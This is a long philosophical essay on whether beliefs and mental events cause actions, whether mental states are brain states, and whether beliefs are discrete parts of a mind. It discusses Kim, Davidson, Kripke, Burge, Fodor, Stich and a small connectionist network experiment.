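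Beebee keeps absences out of the network because there would be far too many of them. Suppose Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but one month she stops and they die. If her failure to water them caused their death, then so did everyone else's failure to water them, and so did the absence of any other event that would have watered them. People blame Flora because she had been watering the orchids, and they blame a dog's owner rather than a stranger for the dog's untreated eye because the owner had a duty to look after it. Beebee doesn't think that habits and duties can determine what causes what.

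Steward could answer that all these facts mattered, and that we mention only the ones worth mentioning. Beebee grants that her opponents can also give this answer. So the choice between the two accounts matters less for belief than one might expect. Both can agree that the man took his umbrella because he believed that it would rain, and neither requires this sentence to name an inner item that moved his arm. They disagree about whether the sentence reports a case of causation or only gives information about one.

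### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer an account of what we could learn from such a sentence. As Beebee sets it out, they distinguish two ways of explaining why something fragile broke. A "process" explanation describes what actually brought about the break, such as the way certain molecules were bonded. A "program" explanation cites a property that ensures there is *some* structure of the right sort, without specifying which. Jackson and Pettit give the example of a piece of matter that emits radiation. We could explain the radiation by listing the atoms that decayed, or by saying only that some atoms were decaying. The list is more detailed, but from the second explanation we learn that there would still have been radiation if other atoms had decayed instead.

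The vase's molecular structure caused it to break, and its fragility ensured that it had a structure of that kind. Similarly, activity in the man's nerve cells moved his arm. His belief that it would rain, together with his wish to stay dry, ensured that there would be activity of a kind that takes a person to the umbrella stand. He would still have taken the umbrella if slightly different cells had been involved, but we could not learn that just from a complete record of the cells that fired.

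The drawback of this account is that neither the belief nor the fragility is itself causally efficacious. Jackson and Pettit reserve efficacy for the underlying properties, so the belief doesn't help move the arm but only guarantees that something else will. Steward, by contrast, thinks that mattering is already a way of being a cause and doesn't require an underlying efficacious property.

### Triggering and structuring causes

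The American philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to show that a belief's content makes a causal difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later papers, he distinguished the cause that triggers an effect from the cause that explains why the trigger has that effect. In one of his examples, a terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and days later the general turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. Planting the bomb is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key caused an explosion instead of just starting the engine.

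The knock was the triggering cause of the vase's breaking. A structuring cause might be that the potter made the walls too thin. The fragility is the condition the potter produced, and it explains why the knock did so much damage, but strictly speaking it is neither kind of cause.

The man's glance at the clouds triggered his reaching for the umbrella. To find the structuring cause, Dretske looks at how the man learned to deal with rain. Suppose that as a boy he had a kind of inner state that tended to occur when rain was coming. Because the state indicated rain, and because umbrellas keep people dry, he learned to fetch an umbrella when it occurred. What the state indicated therefore helps explain why it now causes him to reach for an umbrella rather than do something else.

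Dretske's account gives content a larger causal role than program explanation does, but that role is mostly in the past. It explains why the man is disposed to fetch an umbrella when he expects rain, whereas we wanted to know what his belief contributed this morning. The account also works best for familiar beliefs. Someone who learns that her house is about to slide into the sea will run outside, even though no earlier landslide has trained her to. Dretske would have to explain her belief as a combination of elements that she learned separately.

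Dretske's account also requires an inner structure whose connections learning can change. This needn't conflict with Marcus's arguments against token states, because the structure could be an object or an arrangement of nerve cells, and believing could be the condition of having it. But then the connections belong to the structure, and it is a further claim that this structure is the belief.

### Mental events and idle properties

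Beliefs pose a problem because they aren't events, but mental events pose a different one, at least on Davidson's theory that they are physical events covered by physical laws. Critics infer that the sister's decision to ring her brother moved her hand only through its physical properties. If so, the fact that it was a decision made no difference, and being a decision was an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own.

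The philosopher Ernest Sosa illustrated the worry with a gunshot that kills a man. The shot was a loud noise, so a loud noise killed him. But he would still have died if the gun had had a silencer. Steward describes another case, in which two experimenters are testing a device that lights matches by remote control. One is to signal by moving his hand up and down, and the other is to press a button when he sees the signal. The first waves a match about to attract his colleague's attention and accidentally scrapes it against the box, too gently to light it. His colleague sees the movement and presses the button, and the match lights. The striking of the match was also the signal, so it caused the match to light, but the match didn't light *because* it was struck.

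Davidson could point out that his argument starts by assuming that mental events have physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but says it doesn't remove every form of the worry. As the gunshot example shows, we can accept that the loud noise killed the man and still doubt that its loudness had anything to do with his death.

Kim developed the worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). For Kim, an event consists of something's having a property at a time, so the argument concerns the man's *believing* that it would rain and not some item that we might also describe as a belief. Applied to the umbrella, it goes roughly as follows:

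1. The movement of the man's arm had a sufficient physical cause, such as the condition of his brain just beforehand.
2. His believing that it would rain was not identical with that physical cause.
3. If something has a sufficient cause, nothing separate that is present at the same time also causes it, unless there are two independent causes, as when two gunmen hit a man at the same moment.
4. The man's belief and the condition of his brain were not independent causes of this sort.
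5. So his believing that it would rain did not cause his arm to move.

Kim didn't want to accept this conclusion about beliefs, so he gave up the second step and identified believing with a physical condition, though perhaps a different one in each kind of creature. Others reject the third step. They say that if one cause depends on another, one can be sufficient without ruling out the other. The vase broke because it was fragile and because its molecules were arranged in a certain way, and nobody thinks these were independent causes, like the two gunmen. Kim would reply that this dependence shows only that the arrangement of the molecules was the sole cause.

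*What does Causality have to do with Necessity?*, which defends the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view of causation, questions the first step, that every physical event has a "complete" or sufficient physical cause. Anscombe pointed out that "sufficient" is ambiguous. If a man catches a disease from one meeting with an infected person, there was enough contact to infect him, but it doesn't follow that he was bound to catch it. This is a good reason not to assume that causes make their effects inevitable, but it doesn't defeat Kim's argument. He could say instead that the physical circumstances fixed how *likely* the arm was to move. If they did, we would still have to ask what the belief could contribute.

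### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes" (1993) by rejecting the question of which of an event's properties are responsible for its effects. On his view, one event causes another however we describe them, so it makes no sense to say that an event causes something only "as physical". He remarked that the United States' invasion of Panama had the same consequences whether or not anyone called it Operation Just Cause.

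This is an unsatisfying reply to the gunshot example. Unlike a name, which we give to an event, loudness is a feature the event has, and we can sensibly ask whether that feature mattered. Davidson can consistently refuse to say that the feature "caused" anything. But he insisted that reasons *explain* actions by causing them, and an explanation has to pick out the relevant features.

He also argued that mental properties do make a difference. By his principle of supervenience, two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. Physical differences affect what events cause, so he concluded that mental differences matter too. But by the same reasoning, loudness would matter. Two shots can't differ in loudness without differing physically, but the loudness of this shot was irrelevant to the man's death.

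Davidson's best point may be the more modest one that the rough laws he allowed for connect decisions with actions, while no similar regularity connects loudness with death once we take the bullet into account. If rough laws are enough to make a property relevant, the sister's decision mattered as a decision. But his argument for monism fails if rough laws are also enough for causation, so he would have to explain why they are enough for relevance but not for causation.

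### If beliefs are not particulars

Some of these problems disappear if Marcus and Steward are right that there are no individual states of belief. We no longer have to say when the sister's trust began. We also can't ask whether her belief led her to hand over the keys through its mental or its physical properties, because there is no single state that has both. We can ask this kind of question about a gunshot, because it is a single event that is both loud and deadly. If the fact that she trusted her brother mattered, then her *trusting* him mattered, and we need nothing further to show that it did.

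If a belief isn't an event, we are also less tempted to see it and a brain state as rival causes of the same arm movement. Steward gives the example of oil that floats on water because it is less dense. This is a causal explanation, but being less dense isn't an event that comes before the floating. A physicist could describe the forces on the oil in much more detail, and its lower density would still explain why it floats.

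Kim could still make the exclusion argument in terms of facts. If the fact that the man's brain was in a certain condition was enough, in the circumstances, for his arm to move, why should the fact that he believed it would rain matter as well? Telling him that the forecast has changed can change his belief, but it also changes his brain. If supervenience holds, nobody could ever change the belief alone to see what happened. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how believing is related to the brain's condition. If they are the same general state, as Lewis's argument suggests, there is nothing to exclude. If believing only depends on the brain, those who think it helps cause the action have to show that it is relevant in the way the vase's fragility is, and not irrelevant like the loudness of the shot.

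Giving up token states does not explain how noticing and deciding cause actions, because these are events. One can still ask whether the sister's decision moved her hand because it was a decision.

Davidson's original challenge, to distinguish the reason someone acted on from other reasons they had, also remains. A review of Marcus's *Rational Causation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers Dara, who has to review a restaurant and also has a sweet tooth. The review would justify her going, but the sweet tooth may be why she went. Someone who thinks of reasons as inner items can say that one item led her there while the other did nothing. Someone who explains her visit by facts might ask whether she would have gone without a review to write. But she might have gone for the desserts if she had no review to write, and for the review if she had no sweet tooth. In that case, the test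 doesn't tell us which reason she acted on. Inner items don't fully solve the problem either. As Brewer's hypnotist shows, one belief can cause another, and be a good reason for it, without being the person's reason for it.

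## Could the same brain event have lacked its meaning or its feel?

Suppose someone claims that the pang the sister felt on Monday night was a certain discharge in her brain. A critic can dispute this without examining her brain. The same discharge might not have hurt if the rest of her brain had been different, but it is hard to see how that very pang could have existed without hurting. If the discharge could have occurred without hurting and the pang could not, they are two separate events.

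A feature is essential to a thing if the thing could not have existed without it, and accidental if it could have. A teacher could have existed without being a teacher, but perhaps not without being human. Buchanan and Grzankowski use this distinction to state the critic's argument in a form that covers content as well as feeling:

1. Every individual mental state that has a feel or a content has it essentially.
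2. No individual brain state has a feel or a content essentially.
3. So no individual mental state that has a feel or a content is a brain state.

They say the argument works equally well for events. It therefore applies to pangs and passing thoughts even if, as Marcus holds, there are no token states. The version about feeling comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, and the version about content from Tyler Burge.

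### Pain and C-fibres

Place and Smart had assumed that sensations are brain processes but might not have been. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that no identity can be contingent in this way. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, though someone else might have done so, and then "the inventor of bifocals" would have picked out someone else. "Benjamin Franklin" picks out the same man in every possible situation in which he exists. Kripke calls an expression of this kind a rigid designator. If two rigid designators, a and b, pick out one thing, there is no possible situation in which they pick out two. With □ for "necessarily":

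if a = b, then □(a = b)

Kripke applies this to a particular pain that Jones feels, A, and the brain state, B, that a physicalist identifies with it. It seems that Jones's brain could have been in state B while he felt no pain. If so, B could have existed without A, and they are not identical. The physicalist might answer that A would still have existed but would not have been a pain, just as Franklin could have existed without inventing anything. Kripke finds this absurd, because it implies that a headache you once had could have existed without being a sensation at all. He adds that Jones, it seems, could have had the same pain even if his brain cells had been arranged differently, whereas B could not have existed without that arrangement of cells.

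The version about kinds concerns the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Philosophers use this stimulation as a stand-in for whatever physical process goes with pain. Kripke takes "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" to be rigid, meaning that each term refers to the same thing in every possible situation. So if the claim is true, neither could occur without the other, yet it seems that either could.

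Appearances of this sort can be misleading. Heat is the motion of molecules and, on Kripke's view, could not have been anything else, yet it also seems that it might have turned out to be something else. He explains this illusion by the fact that we pick out heat by a sensation it produces in us. There could have been creatures who had this sensation when something else was present, or who stood by a fire and didn't have it. When we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining one of these situations.

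The same explanation fails for pain, because we don't pick out pain by a further sensation it produces. Someone who feels exactly as if she were in pain is in pain. So if we can really imagine C-fibre stimulation that nobody feels as pain, we are imagining it without pain. Kripke illustrates this by supposing that God is creating the world. To create heat, God only has to make molecules move, and making creatures that feel this motion as heat is a separate task. After creating C-fibre stimulation, God would still seem to have to make it hurt instead of tickle, but this further step would be unnecessary if the stimulation were the pain.

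Kripke did not claim to have proved that physicalists cannot answer his argument. He also said much less about individual pains than about kinds, though he thought that identifying individual pains with brain events would raise similar problems.

### Two ways to resist Kripke

One reply is that Kripke has misdescribed the case of heat. Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, says that when he wants to know what he means by "heat", he moves closer to the stove. He perceives the heat itself, rather than noticing a sensation and defining heat as its cause. Similarly, he can conceive of his dog Lilly turning out not to be an animal, although she is one and could not have been anything else. He is then thinking of Lilly, not of a robot that looks like her. Her not being an animal seems possible only because he needed experience to find out that she is one.

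Soames thinks a physicalist can say the same about pain. We can't know without investigation that pain is C-fibre stimulation, so we can conceive of one without the other, but it doesn't follow that one could have existed without the other. This removes Kripke's reason for treating pain as a special case. A physicalist would still need an argument such as Lewis's to show that the identity holds.

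Another reply is to deny that pains hurt essentially. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued in 1974 that Kripke's claim sounds obvious because it resembles the truism that, necessarily, all pains hurt. It is also necessary that all husbands are married, but no husband had to marry. Similarly, an event that is in fact a pain might have occurred without hurting if the laws of nature had been different. Soames makes a related point about rigidity. "Blue" is rigid because it picks out the same colour in every possible situation, but a blue door could have been green. So even if "pain" is rigid, it doesn't follow that each pain had to be a pain.

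Soames then describes how a pain might not have been a pain. Suppose a pain is an inner state that detects injury and makes the creature want to avoid more of it. In a differently built brain, "D-fibres" might counteract the C-fibres, so that stimulating the C-fibres produced pleasure. That stimulation would then have existed without being a pain. But Soames has doubts about this account of pain. He imagines a creature that hears pleasant music whenever it is injured and then reacts much as we do to pain. He isn't confident that it feels pain, and concludes only that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive.

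Buchanan and Grzankowski think that Feldman's distinction doesn't help, because we can ask directly whether one particular pang could have occurred without hurting. Most people would say no, but they admit that someone already convinced that the pang is a brain state should say yes. So the intuition has some weight, but a committed physicalist can consistently reject it. Kripke's converse problem is easier to answer. When we seem to imagine the sister's pang without its discharge, we may be imagining a different pang that feels exactly the same.

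### Water, elms and arthritis

The argument about content doesn't depend on how anything feels. It starts from externalism, the view that what people think depends partly on things outside them. In the best-known example, from *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid its inhabitants call "water" fills its lakes, looks and tastes like water, and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ.

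In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Putnam supposes that an Earthman, Oscar₁, was exactly like his counterpart, Oscar₂, in appearance, feelings and inner speech, but Oscar₁'s word "water" referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ. Putnam argues that when we call something water, we mean that it is the same liquid as the stuff around us, whatever that turns out to be.

Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two Oscars couldn't be exact duplicates. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but when he says "elm" he still means elms. On a planet where people used the two words the other way round, his duplicate would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

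Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that what a person thinks, as well as what their words mean, can depend on how other people use those words. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he gives up the idea. Burge then asks us to imagine that the man's body had exactly the same history from birth, and that he heard and said the same words, but that other people used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that the man would then never have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, because the people around him didn't use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, he knew no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the idea. He would have had a different belief, which would have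 been true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, views of this kind were in the minority for at least a decade after Burge first discussed them, but philosophers now rarely question them. Davidson was one of those who doubted the arthritis case. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, he says he once thought arthritis had to come from calcium deposits. If he and a better-informed friend had both said "Carl has arthritis", a careful reporter would have mentioned Davidson's mistake. He took this to suggest that the two didn't have quite the same thought. But Davidson accepted externalism for another reason. He thought our words and thoughts get their content from what causes us to have them, so a thought we have only when we see the moon is probably about the moon.

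### From content to identity

Burge used his example against token identity. Gibbons (1993), in *Identity without Supervenience*, reconstructs the argument along these lines:

1. Let b be the event in the man's brain that goes with his thought that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. In the imagined situation, b occurs but the man has no thought with that content.
3. A thought has the same content in every possible situation in which it occurs.
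4. So b is not the thought.

This argument is about what gives a thought its content, not where the thought occurs. A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says Putnam's slogan is misleading on this point. For Burge, the content is in the head, but what makes it that content lies partly outside. The thought therefore can't be an event whose nature is fixed only by what goes on in the head.

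Some philosophers hope to escape the argument by looking for "narrow" content, which both Oscars would share despite the difference between H₂O and XYZ. Gibbons thinks this misses the real problem. If a thought is a brain event, its content depends on how that event is related to other things, such as its causes and effects. On almost any theory, the same brain event could have had different relations, and so a different content or none. Premise 3 would then conflict with token identity even if externalism were false.

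### Is a thought like a sunburn?

Davidson answered by comparing thoughts to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but sunburn is still a condition of the skin. If two people's skin looked exactly alike but the sun had burned only one of them, only that person would be sunburned. Similarly, two people could be physically alike but have different thoughts, and each thought could still be in the thinker's head.

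The analogy works well against the argument that a brain state can't be a thought about something outside the brain because no brain state presupposes that anything outside exists. Davidson says that some descriptions of events presuppose that other things exist, but the events themselves presuppose nothing. A man can be described as Davidson's paternal grandfather only if Davidson exists, but that man could have existed without having any grandchildren.

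It is less effective against Burge. Suppose the sister's shoulders are red after a day at the beach. The same redness could have come from a lamp, and then it would not have been sunburn. If thoughts are like that, the same event could have been a different thought, and premise 3 is false. But Davidson accepts the premise and calls its denial absurd. A critic could also object to Davidson that if *this sunburn* could not have come from a lamp but the redness could have, the sunburn isn't the redness. Whether the example helps Davidson depends on whether a sunburn is essentially a sunburn, which is the same kind of question as the one about thoughts.

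Davidson adds that the two thinkers are separate physical objects with different causal histories. This reply works for Putnam's Oscars, who have two brains and so two brain events. But Burge's patient is one man in two possible situations. To extend the reply to him, Davidson would have to say that the event in the man's brain could not have had a different history. Yet Burge stipulates that the man's body has the same history in both situations, which differ in how other people use a word. Presumably, that particular discharge in his brain could still have occurred if dictionaries had defined "arthritis" more broadly.

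Gibbons uses similar analogies but gives up premise 3. A table could have been made as a purely decorative object, so it isn't essentially a table, even though we sort furniture by its purpose. A wedding depends on customs and laws that extend far beyond the church, yet it takes place inside the church and starts at noon. Gibbons suggests that a thought could likewise be an event in the brain whose content depends on the outside world. He also shows that Burge can't derive premise 3 from the way we tell thoughts apart. Even if we count physical objects as the same when they are in the same place at the same time, it doesn't follow that an object could never have been anywhere else.

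One objection to Gibbons is that the patient's thought is false in the actual situation but would be true in the imagined one, although his thigh is the same in both. Gibbons replies that sentences can also vary in this way. A true written sentence about who is president would have been false if its words had meant that snow is green.

In a footnote to his 1979 paper, Burge had already questioned the comparison with sentences. We can identify a sentence by its spelling, without knowing what it means, so the same sentence could clearly have meant something else. If we assume that we can identify a thought without its content, we assume that it is something like a brain event, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the analogy as proof, but it doesn't show that Gibbons is wrong. He also has a separate reason for his view, that identity would explain how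 thoughts move our bodies.

### What has its content essentially?

Marian David argues in *Content Essentialism* that "Beliefs have their contents essentially" has three readings, and that only two of them are obviously true. "Belief" may mean the proposition someone believes, which is itself a content and so could hardly have had a different one. "Belief" may also mean a general state, such as believing that flies are insects. To be in that state is to believe a particular proposition, so believing a different one would be a different state.

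The third reading concerns token states, and here David thinks the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a person believes something by having a sentence in her head. She could have had the same sentence even if it had meant something else, and her token state might then have been the same state with a different content. Burge relied on our ordinary ways of telling beliefs apart, but David finds that these don't cover token states. When we say the mother and the sister hold the same belief, we mean that they believe the same thing. It would be odd to say that both believe the brother is honest but that their beliefs that he is honest differ.

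David's finding weakens Burge's argument about beliefs more than his argument about passing thoughts, because people do talk about individual thoughts as things that happen. Gibbons imagines a detective who says it suddenly struck him that something was out of place on the piano, and that the culprit would have escaped if this had happened a few seconds later. He seems to be talking about one particular thought and when it might have occurred. But nothing he says implies that this thought could not have had different content.

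David also doubts that dualists can explain essential content better than physicalists can. It is puzzling how an arrangement of brain cells could have a content essentially, but the same puzzle arises if beliefs consist of immaterial soul-stuff. We can still ask why the immaterial idea that represents a cow in a meadow couldn't have represented flies on a wall. Dualism may seem to do better only because dualists have told us so little about what such an idea is.

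### Keeping both the essence and the identity

Physicalists could deny that beliefs are brain states and instead treat a token belief as a larger physical state, made up of the brain and part of its surroundings. Buchanan and Grzankowski reject this view because it spreads a belief across space and time. They want beliefs to be in the head and to have their content essentially.

They solve this by accepting that there are many more things than we usually count. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. Suppose something has five independent features, two essentially and three by accident. It would be arbitrary to deny that something else, in exactly the same place, has three of them essentially and two by accident. By this reasoning, a brain state that represents something only by accident coincides with another physical thing that represents it essentially. They identify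 the belief with that other thing.

The philosopher Kit Fine calls a thing taken together with one of its features a "qua-object". The particles that make up a chair could have come together by chance, and then they would not have been a chair. But the particles *qua* designed for sitting could not have existed without that feature. Similarly, if n is a brain state and F is the physical feature that gives it its content, the belief is n-qua-F. The belief has the same location as n but isn't identical with it.

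This proposal avoids the contradiction, but if every combination is allowed, the sister's head also contains something that is essentially a Monday pang and something else that is essentially a pang about a telephone. We would need a reason for saying that her pang is one of these things and not another. Token identity also becomes a weaker claim, because the pang is no longer the discharge that a neuroscientist would record. Buchanan and Grzankowski acknowledge that if n already does everything needed to move the body, it is unclear what adding F contributes, and they leave this causal problem for another occasion. The proposal also works only if some physical feature is enough for content or pain, which many critics of physicalism deny.

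### Constitution, realization and dependence

Physicalists can also accept the argument's conclusion and claim something weaker than identity. One option is constitution, the relation between a lump of bronze and the statue it makes up, which Brewer used as a model for decisions. In 1980 the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that materialists need only claim that physical events make up mental ones, rather than merely accompany them. The sister's pang would then consist entirely of brain activity but still be a different event from that activity. Buchanan and Grzankowski object that a physicalist should be able to say which physical thing the pang is. Boyd could reply that the pang is a physical thing because of what makes it up, and that it needn't also be on a list of brain events under another name.

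Realization is a relation between a role and whatever plays it. On Soames's sketch of pain, C-fibre stimulation realizes pain in humans if it detects injury and has the right effects on what they want and do. A different physical state could play this role in an octopus, and Soames allows that even a non-physical being might have something that played it. So a physicalist who relies on realization can still say that everything that plays a mental role is in fact physical, but not that pain is physical by its nature. If there are no token beliefs, realization also suits belief better than constitution does. Constitution requires a token belief for the brain activity to make up, whereas a person can believe something because a physical condition she is in plays the right role.

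Dependence, which Davidson called supervenience, is a weaker relation still. If externalism is true, beliefs depend on physical facts about more than the brain. What Burge's patient believes also depends on other speakers, and what Oscar₁ believes depends on what is in the lakes. The physicalist would then have to give up the idea that we could work out what a person believes from a complete description of her head.

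The strength of the dependence also matters. *Content Essentialism* notes that some physicalists claim only that mental facts depend on physical facts by a law of nature. A dualist can accept this, since she may believe that brain events produce pangs by a law of nature without being pangs. Kripke therefore thought a materialist must claim that mental facts follow *necessarily* from the physical facts. That claim is easier to believe about content than about feeling. Once God had made the dictionaries, the patient, the doctors and everything they did, it isn't clear what more he would have to do to make the patient's belief about arthritis. But he would still seem to have to make the discharge hurt, and calling the relation constitution or realization doesn't explain why that appearance is mistaken.

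## Must each belief be a separate part of the system that has it?

If a physical condition of the sister's brain makes it true that she trusts her brother, the same brain also makes it true that she believes it is Monday and that he finishes work at six. This leaves open whether each belief has its own part of the brain. The question is easy to miss because "discrete" can mean separate in time or separate as parts. A church clock strikes twelve times with a single bell, so its strokes are discrete in time, but no part of the clock belongs to the seventh stroke alone. Twelve books on a shelf are discrete parts, although nothing is happening on the shelf. If belief is a state, beliefs are not discrete in the way the strokes are, but they could still be discrete parts, as the books are.

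### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that each belief is a separate part of the mind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later work, he argued that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar. On his view, a woman believes that her brother is honest if her mind keeps a sentence of this code with that meaning and uses it as a premise in working out what else is true and what to do. If she hopes that he is honest, her mind keeps a sentence with the same meaning but uses it differently. One of his main arguments was that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the sister trusts the brother can also think that the brother trusts the sister, as we would expect if both thoughts consist of the same inner words in a different order.

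The American philosopher Stephen Stich explained what a theory of beliefs as sentences in the head has to claim in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. He asks us to imagine finding a tiny screen in his head covered with English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's history of Rome, they would hardly be his beliefs. Suppose instead that they match what he believes, so that a sentence about an elephant appears when an elephant arrives and vanishes when it leaves. Even this would not be enough if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything he thought or did. The sentences must also have the effects that beliefs have. For example, a device might read "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and add "Sven loves pasta" to the screen. If we covered the sentence about Sven being Italian, the device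 would not add the conclusion.

Stich points out that a brain could carry sentences without containing visible letters, as a cassette tape of a book does. He accepts that the theory makes sense, but argues that one version doesn't fit what people ordinarily mean by belief. In the book's next chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he describes Mrs T, whom his family employed when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated", but she could not say what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive or dead, or what dying was. Almost everyone Stich asked was sure that she no longer believed what she was saying.

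Suppose her illness had erased most of the lines on her screen but left this one. On the version Stich criticises, a line is a particular belief because of how it *would* interact with other lines if they were there. Mrs T's line would still interact with them as it always had, so the theory implies that she kept the belief. Stich concludes that ordinary judgements about belief are holistic, meaning that whether someone holds one belief depends on many of their other beliefs. His eight-year-old son could say "E = mc²", but Stich was reluctant to credit him with the belief that a physicist expresses in the same words.

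A defender of mental sentences could reply that Mrs T kept the sentence but lost the belief, because a sentence counts as a belief only alongside the right others. That seems reasonable, but it gives up part of the original view that each belief is a separate item. The sentence would still be separate, but the belief would depend on many of the others too.

### Beliefs with no line of their own

In a review of Fodor's book, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess program's designer telling him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit came from the way its rules worked together.

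Dennett does not think this is a reason to take the remark back. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report in *AI Wellbeing*, he holds that a system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Fodor answered that a program can follow a rule without representing it. He thought a belief explains what someone does only if something with that content helps produce the behaviour, and nothing with the content "get the queen out early" helped choose the program's moves.

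The two philosophers may be thinking of different cases. The queen habit is more like a style of play than like the sister's belief that her brother finishes work at six. She learned this on a particular day and can combine it with new information at any time. But we also credit people with many beliefs that resemble the queen habit. For example, the sister has always behaved as if her stairs would hold her weight, and it isn't obvious that her brain ever recorded that they would.

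The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains belief without stored items. In a 2002 paper, he argues that to believe something is to fit a pattern of dispositions to behave in certain ways, draw certain conclusions and have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise when the belief turns out to be false. Someone who fits only part of the pattern is a borderline case. Suppose the sister defends her brother in every argument and lends him her car, but feels uneasy whenever he is alone with her purse. Her trust is then a borderline case, unlike a line on a screen, which is either there or not. On Schwitzgebel's account, once we have described how she tends to act, think and feel, there is no further fact about whether she *really* trusts him. Mrs T is also easy to describe this way, since she kept the disposition to say a certain sentence but lost nearly all the others that go with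 believing it.

One system can have some beliefs that are separate parts of it and others that are not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each has a file of English sentences recording its goals and observations. A program passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which plans the character's day. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited every resident. This file is much like the screen that Stich imagined, and a programmer could delete one line from it. But a character that invites people to a party presumably also behaves as if guests need to know when to come. The file doesn't need a line about this, because the language model can supply it.

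### Alice's trip to the office

A language model is a large network of simple units that learns from examples. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks of this general kind contain nothing that could be a belief. They start from three assumptions that they find in everyday talk, and call the combination "propositional modularity":

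- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the others stay as they were.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and we can make psychological generalizations about everyone who has a belief with that content.
- Beliefs play a causal role, so on a given occasion one of them may help to produce an inference or an action while another does nothing.

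For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues allow that he could not have had this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators. But given that knowledge, they argue, the belief about the keys can come and go by itself.

Alice wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be there. Either belief, with the desire that goes with it, would explain why she went. According to Ramsey and colleagues, we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief caused her to go. Perhaps she went to see her assistant, and her wish to send e-mail played no part, though it might have led her to go if she had not wanted to see him. This is Davidson's challenge about reasons again, but Ramsey and colleagues add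 a claim about how a mind has to be built if one belief is to cause an action while another that could have caused it does not.

### A network that learned sixteen sentences

In some older computer models of memory, such as "semantic networks", each remembered proposition has its own node, and a programmer can delete that node and leave the rest unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues built a different kind of network, with sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects the next.

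They coded each sentence as sixteen zeros and ones. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. In networks like this, a hidden unit typically computes

hⱼ = f(bⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, bⱼ is a stored number called a bias, and f squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases.

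Ten of the sixteen training sentences were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The resulting network, Network A, also gave correct outputs for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen.

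Network A has in some sense stored the information that dogs have fur, since it answers correctly. But no unit or weight represents only that proposition, and many of the network's 73 numbers contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition helped cause the network's answer about another.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be easy to find. But the two networks' weights differed in many places, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the new proposition. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences.

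Ramsey and colleagues also argue that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature describable in terms of units and weights. They infer that, if minds were like this, the people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a genuine psychological kind. But Fodor used the example of money to argue that a science can generalize about things with no interesting physical feature in common. The inference works only if the description in terms of weights is itself the psychological theory, which is how Ramsey and colleagues want us to take it.

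Some critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activation in the four hidden units when the network receives "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence. This is a good reply, because beliefs last and people have many at once.

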